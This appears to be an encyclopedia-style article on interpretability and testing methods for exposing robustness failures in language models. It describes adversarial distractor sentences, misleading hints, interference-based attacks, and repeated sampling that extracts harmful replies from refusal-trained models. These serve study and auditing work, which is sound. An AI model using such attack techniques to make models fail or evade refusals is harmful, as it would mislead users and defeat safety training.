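# Transparency methods for revealing robustness weaknesses in generative models

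## Generative models, robustness failures and kinds of access

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. The best-known kind, the large language model, writes text in reply to a prompt and runs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers measure these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model with a high benchmark score can still go wrong when someone rewords a question, translates it or adds a misleading line. A model is robust if its behaviour holds up under such changes. Transparency methods give evidence of why a model produced an output, either by examining the inside of the model or by changing its input in planned ways. People who build, deploy or audit models hope to use these methods to find robustness failures before users do.

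### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Software splits the prompt into tokens ("unreliable" might become "un", "reli" and "able"), and the model looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, a step called attention, and then transforms each list separately. The list a layer produces for one token is called an activation, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. Image generators also compute activations, for patches of a picture.

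At the top of the stack the model turns the last token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Take three candidate tokens with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02; at a temperature of 2 they even out to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the next token. At a temperature of zero it simply takes the top candidate every time. People who test robustness like that setting because it takes the luck of the draw out of the result. If the answer changes, the change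 of wording is the likely reason.

Each layer uses weights, numbers that stay fixed once training ends, to compute new activations for each prompt. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Together, these directions are called the gradient. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as helpful answers or refusals of dangerous requests. Both stages push the model towards the right outputs on the training examples, but neither determines how the weights produce them, so the model can learn methods that work only on those examples.

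### What counts as a robustness failure

A robustness failure is a wrong or unwanted output that results from a change of input that should not matter, or from an input outside what the model met in training and testing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, put the idea into a formula. Let *X* be a prompt and *Y* the right answer, let *X′* be a changed prompt with the right answer *Y′*, and let *f* be the model. In slightly simplified notation, a robust model keeps this sum small even under the worst change that the evaluator allows:

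$$L(f(X),Y)+\alpha\,L(f(X'),Y')+\beta\,d\big(f(X),f(X')\big)$$

Here *L* measures error, *d* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the evaluator sets α and β according to what matters in each case. Accuracy and consistency have separate terms because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Whether a generative model counts as robust depends on which changes the evaluator allows. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under another, so a claim of robustness is close to meaningless unless it names the system, the behaviour the system must maintain and the conditions.

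The simplest robustness failures come from harmless rewording. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 7 to 34 billion weights on about twenty rewordings per problem. In one problem, the first of four books is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, for a total of 188 mm. Microsoft's Phi-4 model got this right as originally worded, and again when the question was elaborately polite or set in an artist's studio. When the problem was rewritten as a series of smaller questions, the model replied that it didn't have enough information. On a benchmark of school arithmetic, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems as originally worded, but got every rewording right for 38.2% of them.

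That lower figure is a harsh measure because each extra rewording gives a model another chance to fail. Language models also wrote the rewordings, checked that the answer had not changed, and graded the replies. When Thakur and colleagues used different models in those roles, the ranking of fragile models barely changed. But they did not compare the checks with human judgement, so some of the "harmless" rewordings may have lost information. In contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable shift under paraphrase in how four models chose between attending first to a living being or to an object. This result applies only to the paraphrases tested, and it concerns overall rates, which can stay the same even when individual answers change.

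Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train and test a model and the inputs it receives later. Suppose a bank tests its assistant on tidy typed questions in English, but after launch its customers dictate their questions over a bad phone line, half in English and half in Spanish. The bank's test results then come from a different population of inputs, even though nobody is attacking the assistant and each question may be reasonable. For image classifiers, Owotogbe and colleagues list noise, blur, fog and changes of lighting as conditions worth testing. They also point out that evidence of robustness becomes outdated because the data, the model and the surroundings keep changing after deployment.

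An adversarial input is deliberately worded to make a model fail. A person will ignore the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" if it is added to a problem about coin flips. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used an automated search to find additions like this that cause errors. One language model proposed changes to a maths problem, a cheaper model called DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the changed problem, and a third model judged whether it had failed. They then tried the successful changes on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step, and picked out three sentences that could be attached to any problem. Together the three raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, though that count treats a problem as failed if any one of them caused an error. According to the abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance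 of an error, but in the detailed results it made no difference to R1 and multiplied the errors of a smaller related model by 1.24. A suggestion of a wrong number ("Could the answer possibly be around 175?") doubled R1's errors.

More recent models are vulnerable too. In *Seirênes* (2026), misleading hints from an adversary trained on a small open model also worked on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The hints typically start with a valid step and then introduce a fallacy. Accuracy can fall even without an attacker, as it did in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) when irrelevant material in the prompt became more similar to the question. An attacker needs only one input that works, and a model that is stable under a thousand ordinary edits may still fail on one sentence. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates resistance to the worst-case attack from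 stability, meaning how little the outputs change under small changes of input.

A shortcut that works only on familiar data is harder to spot, because it produces correct answers for the wrong reason. A model asked "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" partly because questions with that grammar tend to be about countries. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) deliberately created this situation by fine-tuning the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. In the familiar pattern, the models still gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time when an antonym replaced a key word (along the lines of "Where is Paris undefined?"). When the facts were moved into another area's pattern, the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight model fell from 0.92 to 0.51.

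MIT's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* illustrates the finding with a nonsense question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but nonsense prompts got the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time. Shaib and colleagues planted the link between grammar and subject in training, so their experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut, but not that they usually do. Results were mixed on models without this special training. OLMo-2's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets dropped from 0.85 to 0.48 under an unfamiliar pattern, while Llama-4-Maverick's score on a test of logical inference went from 0.84 to 0.81.

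### When a failure is hidden

A failure is hidden when a model passes the ordinary tests and nobody knows which input would expose it. Many failures stay hidden because tests report averages. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. People checked about 1,250 of the paraphrase pairs and confirmed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5%, but up to 23% of questions got a different grade after paraphrasing. On a test of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority vote across the paraphrases was 2.3 points below its original score, while the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade on 21.8% of questions. That test has three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), and accuracy counts only correct answers, so a switch between a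 wrong answer and no answer doesn't change it. A right answer lost on one question also offsets a right answer gained on another. The 13 models, which include GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

Medical systems can also change their answers when a question is reworded. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions caused no detectable change in accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would miss this, and two pathologists who phrased the same question differently could get different answers about the same slide.

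### Black-box and white-box access

How well testers can search for such failures depends on their access to the model. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them read and change the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each permits. Black-box testers can run test sets, write attacks by hand, search by trial and error, and reuse attacks that worked on another model. White-box testers can also use gradients to guide a search towards the changes most likely to cause a failure. They can study the model's internal mechanisms and fine-tune it further to bring out dormant abilities. Grey-box access falls between the two and may include, for instance, the probabilities behind each output token. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for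 access to the training data, code, documentation and developer's own test results.

They argue against relying on black-box access alone because a model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Testers have to guess which inputs are relevant, and they tend to miss the same failures that typical test sets miss. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) accepts that black-box access is the weakest kind of access to a trained model but treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the outputs come from the system people will use. A finding about a model's internals matters to a user only if it is connected to some output.

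### Correlation, cause and intervention

Reading a model's activations is not enough to know what they do. Suppose an engineer records Phi-4's activations on hundreds of arithmetic problems and finds a pattern at one layer that mostly appears before wrong answers. The pattern might help produce the errors, or it might just as well reflect the length of the question, if long questions are harder for some unrelated reason. Researchers call a property that a model represents in its activations a feature. A feature usually corresponds to a direction among the activations, and these directions can overlap because a layer may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A pattern that correlates with failure can help flag likely errors, but it is a poor guide to fixing them because removing it may not remove the errors.

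To tell the two apart, the engineer intervenes, which means changing an input or an activation deliberately to see whether the output changes. With the bookshelf problem it could go like this:

1. Run the model on the original wording, which it gets right, and save the activation at the last token of one layer.
2. Run it on the reworded version, which it gets wrong.
3. Run the reworded version again, but on reaching that layer, overwrite the last token's activation with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.
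4. Compare the answers.

If the model now gives 188 mm, something in that activation affected the answer. If it does not, the cause may be at another layer or token, or several parts of the model may carry the same information, so replacing one has no effect. A success is also hard to interpret, because the saved activation contains everything the model computed at that point, which may include the finished answer. Interventions can also push a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to input changes in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, arguing that masking or replacing tokens can create unnatural prompts, and that explanations based on them may not fit the model's normal behaviour.

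### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Many transparency methods produce a detector that scores each prompt by how likely the model is to fail on it. Researchers usually evaluate such a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case (here, a failure) above a random negative one. Suppose the model failed on three prompts, which the detector scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and succeeded on four, which it scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four success scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than three. The failure therefore has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

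A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice, because AUROC does not account for how rare failures are. For example, a model might fail once in a thousand prompts, and a detector might catch 90% of failures but wrongly flag 10% of successes. Over 100,000 prompts, the detector would catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

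The methods fall into a few families that answer different questions. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, and it can work with black-box access alone. In probing, researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from a model's activations, so they can test whether the activations contain signs of a coming failure. Attribution addresses where a failure came from by assigning shares of responsibility for an output to parts of the prompt, internal components or training examples. Decoding turns activations into features or words that a person can read, to show what the model represents at a given point. Lee and colleagues group nearly 70 works in a similar way, with a separate category for methods that disturb internal components and observe the effect. Researchers use these methods to check whether a probe, an attribution or a decoded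 feature has found a cause.

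## Why the internals of generative models are hard to read

An engineer with white-box access can print every weight and activation behind a wrong answer and still not know why the model gave it. Ordinary software is easier to diagnose because a person wrote its rules. If a bank's program blocks a £600 transfer, a programmer can search the code for the daily limit and find that somebody typed 500 instead of 5,000. A language model has no such line, because its procedure exists only as weights learned in training. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* says that its researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network, but not why it results in the behaviour they see. This makes failures hard to diagnose and fix. Phi-4's two replies to the bookshelf problem, 188 mm and a complaint about missing information, came from the same weights, and none of those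 weights is labelled "add the four thicknesses" or anything similar.

Generative models are also hard to read because they have so many parts. A layer transforms each token's list of numbers using units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function to produce a single number. Researchers say the neuron fires when that number is large. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about two and a half working years to look at them all.

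Examining the neurons one by one would not show how they work together. They form about 47 billion pairs, and a computation may involve far more than two neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which small sets of neurons did arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting the range a number falls in. A rule like that could work on every sum in a benchmark and fail on larger numbers, and an engineer who examined each neuron separately could easily miss it.

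### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons are slow to label even when each stands for one thing, and they are harder to label when they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. That same year, researchers at Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

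Polysemantic neurons make errors harder to trace. Suppose an auditor finds that one neuron fires whenever a classifier mistakes a van for an animal. If the neuron responds to both cats and cars, its firing doesn't show which of the two the model has detected, and switching it off to fix the error may make the model worse at recognizing cats.

The number of functions a researcher finds in a neuron also depends on how finely they divide its behaviour. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a team of AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into single testable conditions and then group similar conditions into clusters. A neuron might have one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. A researcher using broader categories could group both under "linking words" and count one function.

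A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, even when those features' directions do not overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, "French" and "polite". If the direction for French is (1, 0) and the direction for polite is (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and now both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so a tool that reads along them recovers each feature perfectly. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features and not by what the neurons respond to. The Alignment Forum note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways a neuron can become polysemantic, such as when a network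 does not represent features as straight directions.

### Superposition and interference

In superposition, the directions overlap because there are too many features to keep them all at right angles. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the normal state of modern networks. For example, Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, turns activations of 4,096 numbers into scores for more than 128,000 tokens, so many of the tokens' directions have to overlap.

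The idea became popular in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. Shi and colleagues recount that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning that most were absent from most inputs.

A network can store two features in one dimension, for example by using +1 for "French" and −1 for "polite". A decoder that sets negative values to zero can read either feature correctly when the other is absent. Polite French text gives 0, however, so the decoder detects neither feature. If such text is rare in training, this causes few errors during training, but a customer who always writes politely in French will run into the failure every time.

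A simple tool can fail to recover a feature that is present in an activation, so the choice of decoder matters a good deal. According to Shi and colleagues, as the two features become rarer, a decoder that cuts off negative values recovers almost all of their variation, while a linear one always leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. In theory, wider layers have a similar gap. If *k* features may be present at once, in any combination, a single linear readout needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as *k*². A slower method that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activation needs a width roughly proportional to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

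A short calculation gives the size of the disturbance. Let feature *i* have the direction $f_i$, of length 1, and let $a_i$ be the strength with which it is present. The activation *h* is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength. To read feature *j*, a researcher takes the dot product of *h* and $f_j$, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

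$$f_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the true strength of feature *j*. Every other active feature *i* adds interference equal to $a_i$ times the dot product of $f_i$ and $f_j$, which measures how much the two directions overlap. The interference is zero when the directions are at right angles.

On ordinary inputs, interference stays manageable because few features are active together, but an attacker can look for inputs on which it adds up. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. The attacker raises the features with positive overlap by 0.02 and lowers those with negative overlap by 0.02. Each change moves the reading of the target by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so together they move it by 1.0, as much as if the target feature had appeared at a strength of 1. If the changes had random signs, they would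 mostly cancel and typically shift the reading by only about 0.03.

### From interference to adversarial examples

Interference can change a model's answer without any change in the evidence for that answer. A toy classifier could store five classes (dog, cat, car, boat and bird, in that order) as evenly spaced directions around a circle. Neighbours then overlap by 0.31 and all other pairs by −0.81. A picture contains 1.0 units of evidence for a dog and 0.8 for a cat, so the right answer is dog. Someone then adds 0.2 units of evidence for a car.

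| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the picture | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Classifier's reading before the change | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Classifier's reading after the change | 1.09 | 1.17 |

The trace of car lowers the dog reading by 0.16 and raises the cat reading by 0.06, so the classifier switches to "cat", although the picture contains no more cat and no less dog than before.

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether real attacks work this way, starting with networks small enough to analyse completely. In their synthetic task, each class has a block of input numbers, and the right answer is the class whose block has the largest total. The network must pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers could recompute the totals after every change to the input to make sure that they had fooled the network and not changed the right answer.

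They then derived the best possible attack of a given size. To turn class *j* into class *k*, the attacker should change the evidence for each class *i* in proportion to

$$f_i\cdot(f_k-f_j)$$

which is how much more class *i* overlaps with *k* than with *j*. If all the directions were at right angles, this would be zero for every class except *j* and *k*. The attacker would have to change the real evidence for those two, and by the time the network changed its answer, the right answer would generally have changed as well. Overlap is what gives the attacker something irrelevant to push on.

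To test the prediction, the researchers ran a standard white-box search called projected gradient descent. It calculates how changing each number in the input would affect the error, moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls it back if the total change exceeds a set limit, and repeats. The search found nearly the same attacks without using the theory. With six classes in two dimensions, the average cosine similarity between the attacks it found and the predicted ones was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random changes scored 0.

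The same account applies to transfer, the tendency of an attack on one model to work on another. Black-box testers rely on transfer when they reuse old attacks. Models that learn from similar data arrange their features in similar ways, so they have similar overlaps. In the synthetic networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar.

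The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, image classifiers with the same kind of layers as a language model, on standard small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10. In most of these models, they inserted a narrow layer to force the classes to overlap. Successful attacks had the geometric pattern that the theory predicts. They also report the same kind of vulnerability without the inserted layer, when a training penalty on large weights had compressed the representation. But no formula gives the right answer for a photograph, so these experiments could check only the pattern of the attacks.

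These models are also all classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, so an attacker cannot shift a thousand of its features by exactly 0.02 each. Interference between features might explain why an irrelevant sentence about cats can make a model get a maths question wrong, but experiments on small image classifiers cannot establish whether it does.

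Several other explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition. Some researchers blame badly placed decision boundaries, the borders between the inputs a classifier assigns to different classes. Others point to the number of dimensions, since an input made of thousands of numbers can be changed in so many directions that a border is nearly always close by. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that training data contain patterns that predict the label well but are too fragile to rely on, and that attacks exploit those patterns. Stevinson and colleagues add superposition to this list, arguing that it is enough to make a network vulnerable but that a network can also be vulnerable without it. The remedy depends on the cause, since wider layers should reduce interference but would probably do little about fragile patterns in the data.

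### The dispute over "clean" neurons

For years superposition was the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who had helped propose it, withdrew his support on 15 October 2026 in an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of models. He re-examined the cat-and-car neuron, looking for one thing that might link the pictures, and concluded that it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

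Cammarata believes that most apparent muddle comes from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and adds others that develop from it. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded strings from web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found more "pr" words, according to an extract reproduced in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*.

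Cammarata's best-known estimate concerns Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In a preliminary audit, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is one end of a neuron's range, strongly positive or strongly negative, so a neuron with a different job at each end can still have one main job per pole. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what the auditor accepts as a single job and on how weak a response can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong responses, in small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons show no arbitrary mixture of jobs.

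The 90% is not directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023, as thezvi points out. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase. Better tools explain some of it and a different standard of success may explain the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

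Cammarata's vision experiments went beyond relabelling, because he could retrain the networks. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but after he changed the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that the small ones represented coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for every kind of car, rather than combining unrelated things. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It describes a language model in which only the few strongest neurons fire for each token, which gives most neurons a single meaning, and uses the model to trace how compression produces polysemantic ones. The two findings may be compatible, since a neuron that represents a coarse concept will look polysemantic to anyone who expects a fine one.

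Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The main issue is how broad a description can be. "Detects V-shapes" could be proved wrong, because it implies that the neuron will ignore a snail's shell. But "detects things connected with the Titanic" could fit almost any ship, and a description that can fit every example after the fact does little to predict what else the neuron will respond to.

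Nanda also doubts that labels for single neurons can ever guarantee a complete picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays blunter criticism from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership.

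A technical companion, co-written by Cammarata, followed on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and relies less on anyone's judgement of what counts as one thing. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs at each run of the model, its average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong outputs with a simulation based on the description, they undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone.

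This partly answers Nanda's objection, because a simulation based on a vague description would perform badly. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they document a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Rare modes are a particular worry for robustness because unusual inputs are the ones likely to activate them. The weak outputs call for similar caution, because the 2.9% rise in error is an average over many texts, and the interference attack works through a thousand changes that are each too small to notice.

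Interference would remain even if each neuron represented a single concept. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and each adds its output to a token's list of numbers along its own direction. That list has only 4,096 dimensions, or one for every 112 neurons, so the directions overlap, meaning they cannot all be at right angles to one another. The attack that Stevinson and colleagues describe needs only this overlap, which Cammarata's claim does not address because it concerns whether a neuron mixes unrelated concepts.

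### Replies without a single decision

Even with a perfect set of labels, it would be unclear which output to explain. A classifier makes one decision per picture, so an explanation can focus on what raised the score for "cat" above the score for "dog". A language model that writes a 300-token reply chooses 300 tokens, each dependent on the ones before it. Phi-4's reply that it lacked the information to solve the bookshelf problem may have started with a word that could equally have begun a correct solution. Once the model has written "there is not enough", the word "information" follows almost automatically. An accurate explanation of that last word would not help, because the reply went wrong earlier.

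The same failure can also take many forms. "I need more details" and "The thickness of the fourth book is unclear" are the same mistake in different tokens. The probability of one exact reply is an odd thing to explain, because even a 300-token reply in which every token had a probability of 90% has an overall probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Researchers can instead compare two candidate tokens at a point that seems decisive, or have a person or another model grade the whole reply and then explain the grade. The comparison can miss an error that began earlier, and the grade adds the grader's own mistakes. Image generators pose the same problem, because an error such as a hand with six fingers is spread across thousands of pixels rather than located in any one of them.

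## What testing outputs alone can establish

A tester can send Phi-4 the bookshelf problem a thousand times and count the wrong answers without understanding any of its neurons. The count is a fair estimate of how often the model fails on that prompt. Black-box access also allows a controlled comparison, in which the tester writes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a patient's name, and checks whether the replies differ. Showing that a failure never happens is much harder, more because of sample sizes and the choice of prompts than because the neurons are unreadable.

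### Telling a real change from chance

At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce two different replies, so one reply to each version of a prompt proves little. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare whole collections of replies instead. They start from the assumption that the change of prompt has no effect, and check whether the replies are compatible with it:

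1. Collect *k* replies to the original prompt and *k* to the changed one.
2. Turn each reply into a list of numbers with an embedding model, a separate program that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original replies, and then of every pair that combines an original reply with one to the changed prompt.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The result is the effect size.
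4. Pool all 2*k* replies, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the effect size again. Repeat this *B* times.

If the change of prompt made no difference, the true grouping is just one more random split, and its effect size should look ordinary. Let *c* be the number of random splits with an effect size at least as large as the true one. The p-value, which is small when the true grouping stands out, is

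$$p=\frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

If 4 of 999 random splits match or beat the true grouping, *p* is 0.005. The splits reuse the replies already collected, so the test needs no new calls to the model, which are usually the main expense.

Rauba and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to a healthcare question changed when it was told to answer as a doctor, a nurse, a comedian, a child and so on. They expected the four medical roles not to change the answers and the four others to change them. With GPT-4, no medical role had a detectable effect, but the comedian and a reviewer for an AI conference did. With Gemma-2-9B, a smaller open model, three medical roles had a detectable effect and none of the others did. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, but the evidence is thin. They tested eight roles on each of nine models and got 18 detections in 72 tests, where chance alone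 would produce three or four at the usual threshold of 0.05. They recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but the significance marks in their results use the ordinary thresholds.

Their second trial is closer to what a hospital would need. They asked models for advice on patients' risk of heart disease, then edited the patients' details. Some edits, such as a new name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group, should. Phi-3 was the best choice for a user who would accept a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5%.

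The test only detects differences that the embedding model captures. The model may assign very similar lists of numbers to "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg", even though the difference matters to a patient. A high p-value therefore means that the tester found no shift in meaning, but there may still have been one. Rauba and colleagues also found that changes were harder to detect in longer prompts.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

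Suppose a model fails on a share *r* of prompts, and a tester draws *n* prompts independently from the same population. The chance that all *n* tests come out clean is $(1-r)^n$. To get a limit with 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100,000 failures a day at 100 million queries a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests can't establish that.

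The same formula gives the number of tests needed to catch a failure that occurs at a known rate. A tester needs about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. One million samples would contain one such failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%.

Benchmark scores can hide a hundredfold difference in error rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Over a million queries, the first makes 1,000 errors and the second makes 10. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the less reliable model has a 37% chance of a perfect score.

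Real test sets often don't meet the formula's assumptions. If a tester makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 questions, the results are not independent, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. The formula also requires a grader that notices every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, 3,000 tests with no detected failures are still consistent with a failure rate of 2 in 1,000.

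Testers can also undercount failures by taking a single reply to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. They first took one reply per request at a temperature of 0, then 10,000 per request at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

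| Model | One reply per request | 10,000 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and with 10,000 replies per request it had many chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The figure for Olmo implies that the judge's error rate was lower than that on Olmo's replies, but some of the increases in the table could still be false positives.

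### Where the test prompts come from

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the population of prompts that the tester sampled, so it no longer holds after a distribution shift. Testers can try to address this by drawing prompts from real use, as OpenAI has done on a large scale.

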